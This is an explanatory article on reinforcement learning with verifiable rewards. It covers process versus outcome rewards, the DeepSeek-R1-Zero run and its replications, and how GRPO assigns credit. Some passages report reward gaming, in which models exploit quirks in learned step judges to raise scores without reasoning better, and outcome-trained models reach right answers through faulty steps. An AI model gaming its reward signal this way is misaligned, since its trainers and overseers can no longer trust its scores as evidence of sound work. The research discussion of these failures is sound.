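# Reinforcement learning on checkable answers and the long reasoning it produces

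## Training a model on right answers alone

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR, trains a language model on problems whose answers a program can check. The model writes a solution, and a program called the verifier compares the final answer with the known one or, if the solution is code, runs it against a set of tests. An algorithm adjusts the model to make solutions like the successful ones more likely. Nobody grades the steps leading to the answer. During 2024 and 2025, several laboratories trained models this way, and the models began to write much longer solutions, in which they checked intermediate results and abandoned failed attempts. Researchers still disagree about how much of this came from the training itself and how much from what people had put into the models beforehand.

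### Predicting, imitating, scoring

Training starts from a base model, which is a language model that engineers have trained only to predict text. In this stage, pretraining, the model processes trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words), and an algorithm shifts its weights, the numbers that determine its output, so that the token that really came next gets a higher probability. Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, a survey of these methods, write the quantity to maximize as an average over texts x:

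(1/|x|) · Σₜ log π(xₜ | all tokens before xₜ)

Here π is the probability the model assigns and |x| is the number of tokens in the text. Every token counts equally, whether it comes from a correct proof or a forum post with a sign error. A base model therefore continues text plausibly but has no special tendency to answer questions well. Its training does include a lot of written mathematics, and some base models are trained on more. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) trained all their base models on roughly 1.5 billion additional tokens of mathematical text before the experiments in *Let's Verify Step by Step*.

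A chain of thought is the intermediate text a model writes before its final answer. In 2022 researchers found that a prompt as simple as "Let's think step by step" got a model to write such text and improved its answers. One reason is that once the model has written a partial result, every later prediction can depend on it. But the written steps need not match the computation inside the network, as Uesato, Kushman and colleagues pointed out in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022).

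Further training can work by imitation or by scoring. In imitation (supervised fine-tuning), people supply complete solutions and the algorithm raises the probability of every token in them, as in pretraining. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own attempts, each attempt receives a score called the reward, and the algorithm makes high-scoring attempts more likely. For grade-school word problems, Uesato and colleagues estimate that scoring requires people to supply only the final number, which is one to four tokens per question, while a worked solution takes hundreds. However, the final number gives the algorithm far less information about what went right.

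### One problem, scored both ways

An outcome reward depends only on the final result, so in the survey's notation it is zero at every token except the last. A process reward is based on the individual steps, so it can be nonzero wherever a reasoning step ends.

Lightman and colleagues illustrate their labelling screen with a problem about a fraction that equals 2/5. The denominator is 7 less than 3 times the numerator, and the task is to find the numerator. A solution might run as follows.

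1. Call the numerator x.
2. The denominator is 3x − 7.
3. So x/(3x − 7) = 2/5.
4. So 5x = 2(3x − 7).
5. So 5x = 6x − 14.
6. So x = 14.

The answer is right, since 14/35 equals 2/5. Suppose two other attempts share the first four steps but go wrong at the fifth by not multiplying the 7 by 2.

| Attempt | After step 4 | Answer | Outcome reward | Process labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 5x = 6x − 14, so x = 14 | 14 | 1 | all six steps correct |
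| Slip | 5x = 6x − 7, so x = 7 | 7 | 0 | four correct, fifth wrong |
| Lucky | 5x = 6x − 7, so x = 7; "double it to undo the 2" | 14 | 1 | four correct, fifth wrong |

The outcome reward gives no credit to the attempt with the slip, despite its four good steps, and full credit to the lucky attempt. Process labels mark the step where each of them went wrong. Lightman and colleagues trained a model on step labels to estimate the probability that each step is correct, then multiplied the estimates to score the whole solution. If that model gave 0.95 to each sound step in these attempts and 0.05 to each bad one, the sound attempt would score about 0.74 and the other two no more than about 0.04.

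On this evidence, process rewards look clearly better, and most research before 2025 pointed the same way. But they were hard to obtain because, although a program could check that the final answer was 14, there was no simple way in 2023 to automate checking the individual steps.

### From 2022 to the end of 2024

*STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022), short for Self-Taught Reasoner, is an early and very simple example of training on outcomes alone. The researchers showed GPT-J, an openly available model with six billion weights, about ten examples of written reasoning and had it attempt thousands of questions. They fine-tuned the original model on the attempts that reached the right answer, without checking the reasoning, and repeated the cycle until scores stopped rising. On a multiple-choice test of common sense, the trained model scored 72.5%, against 73.0% for a fine-tuned model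 thirty times larger. On adding numbers of up to five digits, it scored 89.5%, against 76.3% for a version trained to answer without written reasoning.

*STaR* trains the model on finished solutions, as imitation learning does. Zelikman and colleagues showed that the cycle also approximates reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, because discarding a failed attempt is the same as multiplying its influence by zero. A question that the model never answers correctly provides no training signal, so the cycle stalls. To address this, they showed the model the right answer, asked for reasoning that led to it, and then trained the model on that reasoning with the hint removed.

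Later the same year Uesato and colleagues, at DeepMind, ran the first thorough comparison of the two kinds of feedback, using a 70-billion-parameter model and GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems. Filtering by final answer, as in *STaR*, left 23.5% of the test questions wrong, and imitating human-written solutions left 22.3% wrong. But among questions with correct final answers, human raters found at least one faulty step in 19.8% of the outcome-trained model's solutions, compared with 11.4% of the imitator's. In one of them the model multiplied by two because "there are 2 days in a day" and still arrived at the right number of face masks. These step-error figures are noisy. The 19.8% falls to 7.9% if both raters had to object and rises to 31.7% if one was enough, and the imitator's range overlaps this heavily. The gap is more believable because it survived when a second model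 picked the best of 96 attempts (12.4% against 4.4%).

Uesato and colleagues trained the second model only to predict whether a solution would end in the right answer, yet its judgments agreed with human labels of the steps 85% of the time and with the outcome labels it had trained on 77% of the time. They suspected that recognizing a sound step is easier for a model than working out the answer internally, and they cautioned that this might hold only in mathematics, where bad steps seldom lead to good answers. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a related effect with newer methods, in which a model rewarded only for correct verdicts about whole solutions also became better at judging single steps.

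The case for process labels was strongest in 2023, when Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI collected 800,000 human labels on the steps of 75,000 solutions to problems from MATH, a much harder set of competition questions. They trained one judge on the step labels and another on final answers, then used each to pick the best of many attempts at a question. The step-trained judge picked a correct solution for 78.2% of 500 held-out problems. On recent science and mathematics exams, it scored 72.9% and the answer-trained judge scored 63.8%. Because the two judges had different training data, the team repeated the comparison at small scale with identical data, and the step-trained judge again did better.

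Lightman and colleagues deliberately left out reinforcement learning, so they never trained the solution-writing model against either judge. Their result concerns choosing among solutions, and it leaves open what happens when a model trains for thousands of rounds against a judge that has blind spots. Step judges have a weakness in that setting because they are themselves trained models. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) points out that step judges bring back, at the level of steps, the opacity and openness to gaming that a programmed check of the final answer had removed. According to *VeriGate* (2026), models that train directly on such judges' scores can learn to exploit quirks in the judge and raise the score without reasoning any better.

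In September 2024, OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* introduced o1, a model that writes a long chain of thought before it replies. On the 2024 AIME, a qualifying exam for the US mathematics olympiad, o1 averaged 74% with a single attempt per problem, against 12% for the company's earlier GPT-4o. OpenAI credited reinforcement learning, which it said had taught o1 to correct its mistakes and to switch approach when one was failing. But the announcement described neither the reward nor the training data, and OpenAI hid the raw chains of thought from users, partly, it said, for competitive advantage. Outsiders therefore could not tell whether the company had scored individual reasoning steps, bought demonstrations, or done neither.

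Two months later a group led by the Allen Institute for AI published a full recipe and gave the outcome-only approach its name. The usual reinforcement learning for chatbots, known as RLHF, scores answers with a model that has learned to predict human preferences. Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024), in *Tülu 3*, replaced that model with a function v that looks at a prompt x and a response y:

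v(x, y) = 10 if the answer is verifiably correct, and 0 otherwise

They subtracted a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model and trained on about 30,000 prompts, half of them math problems and half instructions with checkable constraints. Adding a learned judge's score to v made the results worse. The gains were modest. The eight-billion-parameter model went from 84.3% to 87.6% on GSM8K and from 42.0% to 43.7% on MATH, while the 70-billion-parameter model's GSM8K score did not change.

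Two features of the recipe limited what Lambert and colleagues could observe. They applied RLVR last, after imitation and preference training, and they capped responses at 2,048 tokens, which left the models little room to abandon one approach and try another.

### January 2025 and three ways to explain it

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published *DeepSeek-R1*, which describes a model called R1-Zero. DeepSeek made R1-Zero by applying outcome-only reinforcement learning directly to a base model, without first training it on example solutions. The model's solutions grew far longer and came to include checking, reconsideration and changes of approach. Its AIME score rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

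DeepSeek says the training created these behaviours. The company wrote that they "naturally developed", and it had deliberately skipped the imitation stage because it hypothesised that human reasoning patterns might restrict what the model could discover. If training did create them, the base model should show little or no self-checking, and the trained model should solve problems that the base model fails however many times it tries.

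The rival account, amplification, holds that the behaviours were already in the base model at low frequency and the reward made them common. Its best argument is that a reward can only act on text the model has produced, so a habit that never appears in any attempt can't be reinforced. *STaR* ran into this limit, and Zelikman and colleagues acknowledged that their method drew on reasoning ability the model already had. Defenders of creation can fairly reply that the model changes a little with every update, so text that was extremely rare in the first round may be ordinary by the thousandth, and the habits may combine in ways the base model's never did. The dispute is partly over how rare a behaviour must be at the start before it counts as new. It is also partly a matter of measurement, since researchers can count how often a base model reconsiders and can give it hundreds of attempts at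 the same problem.

Some of what people saw may also be a by-product of the update rule and have little to do with reasoning. DeepSeek used GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which samples several answers to a question and compares their scores. As Wang and colleagues write it, GRPO divides each answer's contribution by the answer's length. If a 200-token wrong answer and a 2,000-token wrong answer get the same penalty, each token of the longer one is penalized a tenth as much. Training then discourages long wrong answers less than short ones, so responses could get longer even where the extra text is useless. This mainly helps explain length and does much less to explain why a model would catch a real error, so it can be partly true alongside either of the other explanations.

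Describing R1-Zero's reasoning as "without process design" means that nobody scored the steps or supplied worked examples of them during the reinforcement learning, which fits DeepSeek's description. DeepSeek's engineers still designed parts of the training. They chose the problems and the checks, set how many answers to sample and how long they could run, and wrote a prompt telling the model to reason first and answer afterwards. They also gave the model a reward, weighted equally with correctness, for putting the reasoning between the right tags, regardless of what the reasoning contained. The base model had also been pretrained on text that people wrote, which may well include worked solutions.

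DeepSeek also trained R1, the more polished model it released alongside R1-Zero, on more than right answers. R1's training began with thousands of example solutions in a conversational style, and it included a reward based on the share of words in the chain of thought that were in the intended language.

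## The DeepSeek-R1-Zero run and its replications

R1-Zero is better evidence about outcome rewards than R1, because DeepSeek gave it no example solutions to imitate. DeepSeek describes the run in the January 2026 revision of *DeepSeek-R1* and in the supplement to the *Nature* version, DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025). It included its failed attempts, which companies seldom do, but its account of the run is inconsistent in two places.

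### The set-up

DeepSeek started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, which has 671 billion weights and uses 37 billion of them for any one token. The base model was pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens, and DeepSeek says all of the text came from ordinary web pages and e-books. The company did not deliberately add machine-written text, but it found that some of the web pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. It also acknowledges that the mathematics and code in the corpus exposed the base model to "a significant volume of reasoning trace data".

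Every training question went into the same short template, which asked for reasoning and then an answer. It contained no mention of checking, backtracking or taking a long time. DeepSeek kept the template this simple to observe how the model developed without hints about content.

The accuracy reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. DeepSeek also added a formatting reward, which probably mattered only early in the run. Once every attempt at a question used the tags, they all earned the same formatting points, so their total rewards differed only by correctness.

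The questions came in four kinds, and each kind needed its own check.

| Kind | Questions | What earns the accuracy reward |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 26,000 | The final number, expression or equation matches the reference answer |
| Code | 17,000 | The program passes a set of hidden tests |
| Science | 22,000 | The chosen option is the right one |
| Logic | 15,000 | The chosen option or number is the right one |

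DeepSeek also describes 8,000 tasks that require fixing real bugs from GitHub, where the repaired program has to pass the project's own tests. It isn't clear whether the 17,000 in the table includes them. The mathematics problems range from regional contests to international olympiads, but DeepSeek left out proofs because their correctness is hard to determine. It used only problems from competitions held before 2023 and removed any that shared a run of about ten words with a test question.

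Each training step used 512 solutions, 16 for each of 32 questions, to update the weights once. DeepSeek ran 10,400 steps, for a total of 332,800 question draws and about 5.3 million solutions. The model wrote its solutions in batches of 8,192, enough for 16 steps, so the whole run took about 650 batches.

Like Lambert and colleagues, DeepSeek included a small penalty for drifting away from a reference model. But every 400 steps it replaced the reference with the latest version of the model being trained. The penalty therefore slowed the model's drift during each stretch of training but did not hold it near its starting point. After 26 replacements, R1-Zero could be very far from DeepSeek-V3-Base.

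The run took 512 of Nvidia's H800 chips about 198 hours, or roughly 101,000 GPU-hours. At the rental price of $2 per GPU-hour that DeepSeek assumes, this cost $202,000. That excludes the pilot experiments and the pretraining of the base model, which would cost far more.

DeepSeek's figures for the size of the training set are inconsistent. It says that the 10,400 steps covered the set 1.6 times (1.6 epochs), which implies about 208,000 questions (332,800 divided by 1.6). But the four categories in the table add up to only 80,000, or 88,000 if the bug-fixing tasks are extra. Adding the 66,000 general questions and 12,000 harmlessness questions that DeepSeek lists for R1, which have no right-or-wrong check, gives at most 166,000. Perhaps R1-Zero trained on a larger set than the one DeepSeek describes, or perhaps the 1.6 is a mistake. With 80,000 questions, the model would have seen each one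 about four times and attempted it about 67 times, compared with about 26 attempts with 208,000 questions. The discrepancy matters mostly to people trying to replicate the run, who need to know how many checkable problems it takes.

### What changed over 10,400 steps

The model scored 15.6% on AIME before training and 77.9% after it, with a single attempt at each problem. When DeepSeek had the trained model answer each problem repeatedly and took the most common answer, it scored 86.7%. The average human competitor scored 37.8%.

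A more informative comparison is with DeepSeek-V3, the company's ordinary chatbot, which was trained from the same base model by imitation and conventional reinforcement learning. V3 scored 39.2% on the same exam, so conventional training produced a little over a third of the gain from outcome-only training. On the 2024 Chinese national olympiad, V3 scored 43.2% and R1-Zero 88.1%. The olympiad result deserves some weight because DeepSeek says the exam postdates the base model's training data. AIME 2024 lacks that protection. DeepSeek removed about six million mathematical texts from the pretraining corpus because they overlapped with test questions, but it acknowledges that this filtering can't catch paraphrases.

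Most of the improvement was on hard problems. The MATH collection sorts its questions into five levels of difficulty. On the three easiest levels, R1-Zero quickly reached 90% to 95% accuracy and stayed there. On level 4 it climbed from about 78% to 95%, and on level 5 from about 55% to 90%. The model had little left to gain on the easy questions, so these curves can't show whether the training would have taught it anything about them.

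The gains were also narrow. Training lowered the score on a test of following explicit instructions from 58.6% for the base model to 46.6% for R1-Zero. On Aider-Polyglot, a test of editing code in several programming languages, R1-Zero scored 12.2% and V3 scored 49.6%. These results are about what one would expect from a reward that counts only right answers to exam-style questions.

DeepSeek also tracked how often the solutions used words that signal reflection. It asked three people to list such words and merged their lists into ten: "wait", "mistake", "however", "but", "retry", "error", "verify", "wrong", "evaluate" and "check". By the end of training, these words appeared five to seven times as often as at the start. But this is a raw count, and the solutions got longer during the run, so the words' share of the text must have grown less. "But" and "however" also appear in many sentences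 that don't involve reflection.

"Wait" is a better reflection marker (a word that signals reconsideration in a chain of thought). It was almost absent early in training, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000. DeepSeek takes this as a sign that the model learned different forms of reflection at different stages.

The best-known passage in the paper comes from an intermediate version of R1-Zero. The problem was to find the sum of the real solutions of √(a − √(a + x)) = x, where a is greater than 1. The model squared both sides, rearranged, squared again and arrived at

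x⁴ − 2ax² − x + (a² − a) = 0

A little later it wrote, "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here." It then wrote that it would re-evaluate the problem step by step, went back to the original equation and squared both sides again.

DeepSeek presents this as the model learning to rethink, and calls it an aha moment for the researchers too. The excerpt is weak evidence of rethinking, because it shows that R1-Zero could produce the language of reconsidering but doesn't show it catching an error. The equation above is correct, and can be solved by treating it as a quadratic in a, which factors and leaves one valid solution, x = (√(4a − 3) − 1)/2. In the printed text, the model stops a sound derivation and starts it over, and the excerpt ends before any answer. DeepSeek cut the text between the equation and the interruption, so the model may have made a mistake there and noticed it.

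The second problem with DeepSeek's account is its explanation of why the solutions got longer. *DeepSeek-R1* states that the growth in thinking time was "driven solely by intrinsic adaptation rather than external modifications". But it also reports that the researchers raised the limit on solution length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens at step 8,200 of the run. It attributes a "significant jump" in both accuracy and solution length at that step to this change.

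These statements can't both be fully right. In DeepSeek's defence, the solutions had been getting longer for thousands of steps under the old limit, nobody rewarded length directly, and a higher limit permits longer solutions without requiring them. But a solution that reaches the limit before it states an answer can't earn the accuracy reward, so the limit in effect penalized very long solutions. When the researchers doubled it, they removed that penalty for solutions between the old limit and the new one. The evidence supports at most that the model lengthened its solutions by itself up to a point, and that the researchers then allowed longer ones.

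The word "wait" also spiked at around the same step as the change, which makes the spike harder to explain. DeepSeek could have tested the effect of the change by continuing training from step 8,200 with the old limit and comparing the two versions, but it reports no such run.

### What people decided

DeepSeek's supplement describes a good deal of trial and error before the run, which the phrase "pure reinforcement learning" can hide.

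DeepSeek first tried the method on a 7-billion-weight model and a 16-billion-weight mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its weights for each token. Neither improved meaningfully on AIME. Their longer solutions tended to be repetitive and didn't lead to better answers. DeepSeek saw large gains only after moving to models with 32, 230 and 671 billion weights. Pilot experiments on a model with about 30 billion weights gave it the confidence to try the largest one.

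So DeepSeek chose the base model through experiments, and used AIME to judge them. The Nature supplement calls AIME the "primary validation set". Selecting set-ups by their scores on an exam is likely to inflate the final score on that exam somewhat. I therefore put more trust in the Chinese olympiad result, and in the 75% that the finished R1 scored on AIME 2025, which took place after the model's release.

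DeepSeek also tried rewarding individual reasoning steps but abandoned the approach. It reported that steps are hard to define outside neatly structured mathematics, that it is hard to tell whether an intermediate step is correct, and that models tend to exploit any model trained to score their steps. DeepSeek found step-scoring models useful for picking the best of several finished answers, but not useful enough in large-scale training to justify the extra computation.

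DeepSeek also tried tree search, the technique behind the Go program AlphaGo, in which a program explores many possible continuations and a trained evaluator steers it towards the promising ones. The researchers split answers into tagged parts and searched over them. But there are far more ways to continue a text than a board game, and when they limited the number of continuations to keep the search manageable, the model could get stuck on mediocre ones. They also struggled to train an evaluator accurate enough to guide the search. DeepSeek arrived at its simple recipe partly because these methods had failed, though it says the failures don't prove either method unworkable.

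DeepSeek says the method needs hard questions, a reliable verifier and enough computing power, all of which people have to supply.

### From R1-Zero to R1

R1-Zero's solutions were hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese, so DeepSeek built R1 in further stages. The first stage, which DeepSeek calls a cold start, trained a model to imitate examples based on R1-Zero's solutions. DeepSeek gave R1-Zero thousands of varied questions, had it answer each one several times, and kept the solutions that were correct and readable.

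Human annotators then rewrote some of these in a more natural, conversational style. DeepSeek gave their versions as examples to a language model, which restyled the rest, and people checked the results. The researchers preferred first-person solutions that begin by making sense of the problem and then include reflection and verification, mainly because users find such text engaging. R1-Zero had tended to write "we" or avoid pronouns, while R1 more often writes "I".

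DeepSeek warns that the vivid, chatty style of R1's reasoning mostly reflects "DeepSeek-engineered heuristics" and may lead users to trust the model more than they should. That style is therefore poor evidence of what outcome rewards produce by themselves.

DeepSeek reports scores for each stage of R1's training. Dev1 is the base model after the cold start. Dev2 adds reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, and Dev3 adds imitation training on about 800,000 more examples. A last round of reinforcement learning, which also rewards helpfulness and harmlessness, produces R1.

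| Test | R1-Zero | Dev1 | Dev2 | Dev3 | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (%) | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| Chinese olympiad 2024 (%) | 88.1 | 58.0 | 73.9 | 77.3 | 78.8 |
| GPQA, graduate-level science (%) | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.2 | 71.5 |
| Codeforces programming rating | 1444 | 1534 | 1687 | 1746 | 2029 |
| Following instructions (%) | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |

Dev1 does much worse than R1-Zero in mathematics, which DeepSeek attributes to the small size of the cold-start set. But it does far better than the base model. Training on a few thousand restyled solutions raised the AIME score from 15.6% to 59.0%, about 70% of the gain that R1-Zero made in 10,400 steps. This fits the amplification account well, since it suggests that the base model already had much of the mathematics and mainly lacked the habit of working at length. Defenders of the creation account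 can answer that the solutions had to be discovered first, and that R1-Zero discovered them.

The table also gives some evidence on DeepSeek's guess that imitation would limit what the model could discover. Dev2 is a better test of this than Dev1, because it went through the cold start and then reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, while Dev1 had no reinforcement learning. Dev2 scores about 4 points below R1-Zero on AIME, 5 on GPQA and 14 on the Chinese olympiad, which fits the guess, but it scores much higher in programming.

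The two runs also differ in other ways. All of R1's training used about 41,000 GPU-hours, less than half of what R1-Zero used, and DeepSeek reports the lower limit of 32,768 tokens for R1's first round of reinforcement learning. Dev2 also trained with the language reward, which slightly lowered performance when DeepSeek tested it separately. Any of these differences could explain a gap of a few points. Even so, R1-Zero beat the finished R1 on the olympiad and on GPQA, so some of the work that made R1 pleasant to use may have reduced its ability in mathematics and science.

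### Repeating the run

R1 was peer reviewed at Nature, and Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models* called it rare for an AI company to open its models to outside scientists in this way. According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, the reviewers' comments led DeepSeek to describe the model in less human terms and to say more about its training data. Replication by other groups on other models is a stronger test of the training recipe than peer review.

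DeepSeek ran two such tests itself. In one, it applied the R1-Zero recipe to Alibaba's base model Qwen2.5-32B for more than 10,000 steps. The trained model scored 47.0% on AIME 2024 and 91.6% on a 500-question sample of MATH, about level with Alibaba's early reasoning model QwQ-32B-Preview, which scored 50.0% and 90.6%.

DeepSeek then trained the same base model with trace fine-tuning instead, which is supervised training on chains of thought written by another model. After training on 800,000 examples that DeepSeek had prepared with R1's help, the model scored 72.6% on AIME. For a model of this size, copying a stronger model's solutions worked much better than searching for its own.

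The other test addresses a worry about contamination. Long machine-written reasoning began to spread online after OpenAI released o1 in September 2024, and a base model pretrained on that text might only be repeating it. DeepSeek cites an experiment on Qwen2-Math-7B, which Alibaba released in August 2024, before o1. After about 10,000 steps of the same kind of training, the model scored 22.3% on AIME 2024 and 18.1% on AIME 2025, compared with 7.9% and 4.6% for Alibaba's instruction-tuned version.

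This is reasonable evidence that the method doesn't depend on leaked text from o1. It is weaker evidence that the method doesn't depend on older sources, because a base model built for mathematics has trained on many worked solutions. DeepSeek compares the result with the instruction-tuned version and gives no score for the base model before reinforcement learning, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

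Compared with DeepSeek's early failures, the Qwen2-Math result also suggests that a model's pretraining data can matter as much as its size. DeepSeek concluded from those failures that success depends heavily on the capacity of the base model, and it advises researchers to use large ones. But a 7-billion-weight model that Alibaba had specialised in mathematics improved, while the 7-billion-weight model in DeepSeek's early trials did not. DeepSeek doesn't identify the model that failed, and other details of the training may also have differed.

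Researchers outside DeepSeek began trying the recipe within weeks. The smallest well-known attempt is TinyZero (2025), by Jiayi Pan and colleagues at Berkeley. They used a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers with arithmetic to reach a target, so a few lines of code can check any answer. A Qwen model with 3 billion weights learned to propose a combination, test it and try another, for about $30 of computing. Their smallest model, with half a billion weights, only guessed and stopped. The puzzle is so narrow that this shows little about general reasoning, but it shows that trying and checking can appear at a tiny scale when the task needs exactly that.

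*SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025), by Weihao Zeng and colleagues, is the broadest of these studies. The team trained ten open base models, from half a billion to 32 billion weights, on only about 8,000 problems from GSM8K and MATH. Most gained 10 or more points in accuracy. The team found that a strict formatting reward could hurt weaker base models, which lost reward for badly formatted answers before they had learned to find correct ones. DeepSeek's formatting reward may have been harmless only because its base model was strong enough to satisfy it easily.

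*Open-Reasoner-Zero* (2025), by Jingcheng Hu and colleagues, is the closest match to one of DeepSeek's own runs because it uses the same base model, Qwen2.5-32B. The team replaced GRPO with PPO, an older algorithm that trains a second model to estimate how well an attempt is going, and dropped the penalty for drifting from a reference model. Their model scored 48.1% on AIME 2024, against 47.0% for DeepSeek's, and they reported needing about a tenth as many steps. The similar scores from different algorithms make it less likely that the gain depends on something specific to GRPO.

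For *Magistral* (2025), the French company Mistral applied reinforcement learning to Mistral Medium 3, a model it had already tuned to follow instructions, so this was not strictly zero-RL. But Mistral used no reasoning traces from other models. The model's AIME 2024 score rose from 26.8% to 73.6%.

*Kimi k1.5* (2025), from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, appeared in the same week as R1 and described a much more elaborate training process. Moonshot first trained its model to imitate long worked solutions. During reinforcement learning, it selected problems by difficulty, penalized long answers, and used a trained model to judge whether mathematical answers matched the reference. Kimi k1.5 scored 77.5% on AIME 2024.

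| Run | Starting model | AIME 2024 after training |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | DeepSeek-V3-Base, 671 billion weights | 77.9% |
| DeepSeek's 32B run | Qwen2.5-32B base | 47.0% |
| *Open-Reasoner-Zero* | Qwen2.5-32B base | 48.1% |
| DeepSeek's 7B run | Qwen2-Math-7B | 22.3% |
| *Magistral* | Mistral Medium 3, instruction-tuned | 73.6% |
| *Kimi k1.5* | Moonshot's own model, after imitation | 77.5% |

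In this small sample, the starting model predicts the final score better than the recipe does. Two different recipes applied to the same 32-billion-weight base model scored about one point apart, while DeepSeek's recipe scored from 22% to 78% depending on the base model. Moonshot's Kimi model, trained with extra design work, scored almost exactly the same as R1-Zero, but the table doesn't show how it would have done without that work. The rows also differ in training data and computing power, so the table can't separate the effect of a model's size from the effect of its pretraining data.

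## How a score for the final answer changes the steps before it

The runs compared above began from different models, but in each one a verifier returned a single number for a finished answer. The training algorithm had to turn that number into changes in the probability of hundreds or thousands of tokens, with no information about which tokens mattered. GRPO gives every token in an answer the same credit.

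### One question, sixteen answers

For each question in R1-Zero's training, the current model writes 16 answers. It picks each token at random according to its own probabilities, so the answers differ. The verifier gives each answer a reward r of 1 or 0. (The formatting reward cancels out once every answer uses the tags.) GRPO then computes the advantage of each answer i, which measures how much better or worse it scored than the others in its group:

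Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are right. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of 0.75/0.43, or +1.73, and each wrong answer has −0.25/0.43, or −0.58. *Token Hidden Reward* (2025) notes that with rewards of 0 and 1, the advantages depend only on the share p of right answers in the group. They are √((1 − p)/p) for a right answer and −√(p/(1 − p)) for a wrong one.

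| Right answers out of 16 | Advantage of each right answer | Advantage of each wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +3.87 | −0.26 |
| 4 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 8 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 15 | +0.26 | −3.87 |
| 16 | 0 | – |

When all 16 answers fail, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the group carries no information about how to get the question right. The standard deviation is also zero, so the formula in *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) includes a small constant to keep the division stable. Such groups are common with hard problems. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time will fail all 16 attempts in about 85% of groups, and one that solves it 10% of the time will do so in about 19%.

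Dividing by the standard deviation also gives extra weight to questions the model almost always or almost never gets right, as Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*. Without the division, the only right answer in a group of 16 would get about 23% of the total push that the eight right answers get in a group where half are right. With the division, it gets about 48%. Liu and colleagues treat this as a bias and remove the division in their own version of the algorithm. The division may still help on hard questions, where successes are scarce, but it magnifies a lucky guess just as much as a sound solution.

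### From advantage to probability

In *DeepSeek-R1*, the quantity that GRPO maximizes is an average, over questions x and their sampled answers yᵢ, of

min( ρᵢ·Aᵢ , clip(ρᵢ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·Aᵢ ) − β·D

The ratio ρᵢ is the model's current probability of writing answer yᵢ, divided by its probability at the time it wrote yᵢ. DeepSeek needed the ratio because it used each batch of answers for 16 updates, during which the model kept changing.

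At the first of those updates ρᵢ is exactly 1, so the algorithm moves the weights in the direction that makes yᵢ more probable, by an amount proportional to Aᵢ. Pretraining would use the same direction if yᵢ were a web page. If Aᵢ is negative, the algorithm moves the weights the opposite way. The logarithm of an answer's probability is a sum with one term per token, and Aᵢ multiplies every term. Wang and colleagues treat this multiplier as one of the main differences between training methods. It is always 1 in pretraining, and 1 or 0 in methods that train only on right answers, such as *STaR*. In GRPO it can also be negative, so the model learns from wrong answers too.

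The update changes the probabilities of some tokens more than others, even when they all get the same credit. If the model was already almost certain of a token, the update can hardly make it more probable. Most of the change happens where the model could easily have written something else, for example where it chose between stating an answer and checking it.

The clip function limits how far a batch of answers can move the model. Once a right answer has risen to 1 + ε times its old probability, or a wrong one has fallen to 1 − ε times, the formula no longer pushes it further. A common choice for ε is 0.2. DeepSeek set it to 10 for R1's first round of reinforcement learning. Taken literally, that value limits increases only beyond a factor of 11 and never limits decreases. DeepSeek found that lower values cut off the learning signal for many tokens and that higher ones could make training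 unstable.

The last term is the penalty for drifting from the reference model. D is zero when the two models agree and grows as they diverge. DeepSeek set the weight β to 0.001, which makes the penalty very weak. If the trained model gives some text twice the probability the reference does, the penalty is about 0.0002, compared with an advantage of 1.73 for a right answer in the example above. Liu and colleagues write the objective token by token and include the division by answer length, a division that affects how long the answers become.

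PPO, the older algorithm that GRPO simplifies, uses the same clipping but gets its advantages from a second network, the value model, which predicts the final reward from a partial answer. If the prediction rises over a passage, say from 0.3 to 0.6, the tokens there get positive credit, and if it falls they get negative credit. So PPO could in principle single out the step where a solution went wrong. DeepSeek dropped the value model when it introduced GRPO in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), because a value model is typically about as large as the language model and takes a lot of memory and computation.

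DeepSeek's other argument against the value model is that its task is very hard when the reasoning is long. A model that revises its work may later contradict what it wrote early on, so how a half-finished answer will end is hard to predict. In DeepSeek's tests on MATH with a 16-billion-weight model, PPO did considerably worse than GRPO when PPO's λ setting was at its usual value of 0.95, and nearly as well when λ was 1.

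λ controls how much PPO relies on the value model's changing predictions. With λ at 1, a token's credit is the final reward minus the prediction at that point. With λ at 0.95, the part of the outcome that the value model failed to predict counts 5% less for each token further back. A hundred tokens before the end, it counts for 0.6% of its full value, and nearly all the credit comes from the predictions. So PPO did better when it relied less on the predictions, though this is one comparison on one model. The result also fits *Open-Reasoner-Zero*, in which PPO did as well as GRPO on the same base model.

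### Credit for useless tokens

GRPO gives every token of an answer the same value, according to the book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). In the fraction problem, the lucky attempt reached 14 by doubling a wrong result for no good reason. GRPO would make all of its tokens more probable, including the doubling. It would make all the tokens of the attempt with the slip less probable, including its four sound steps.

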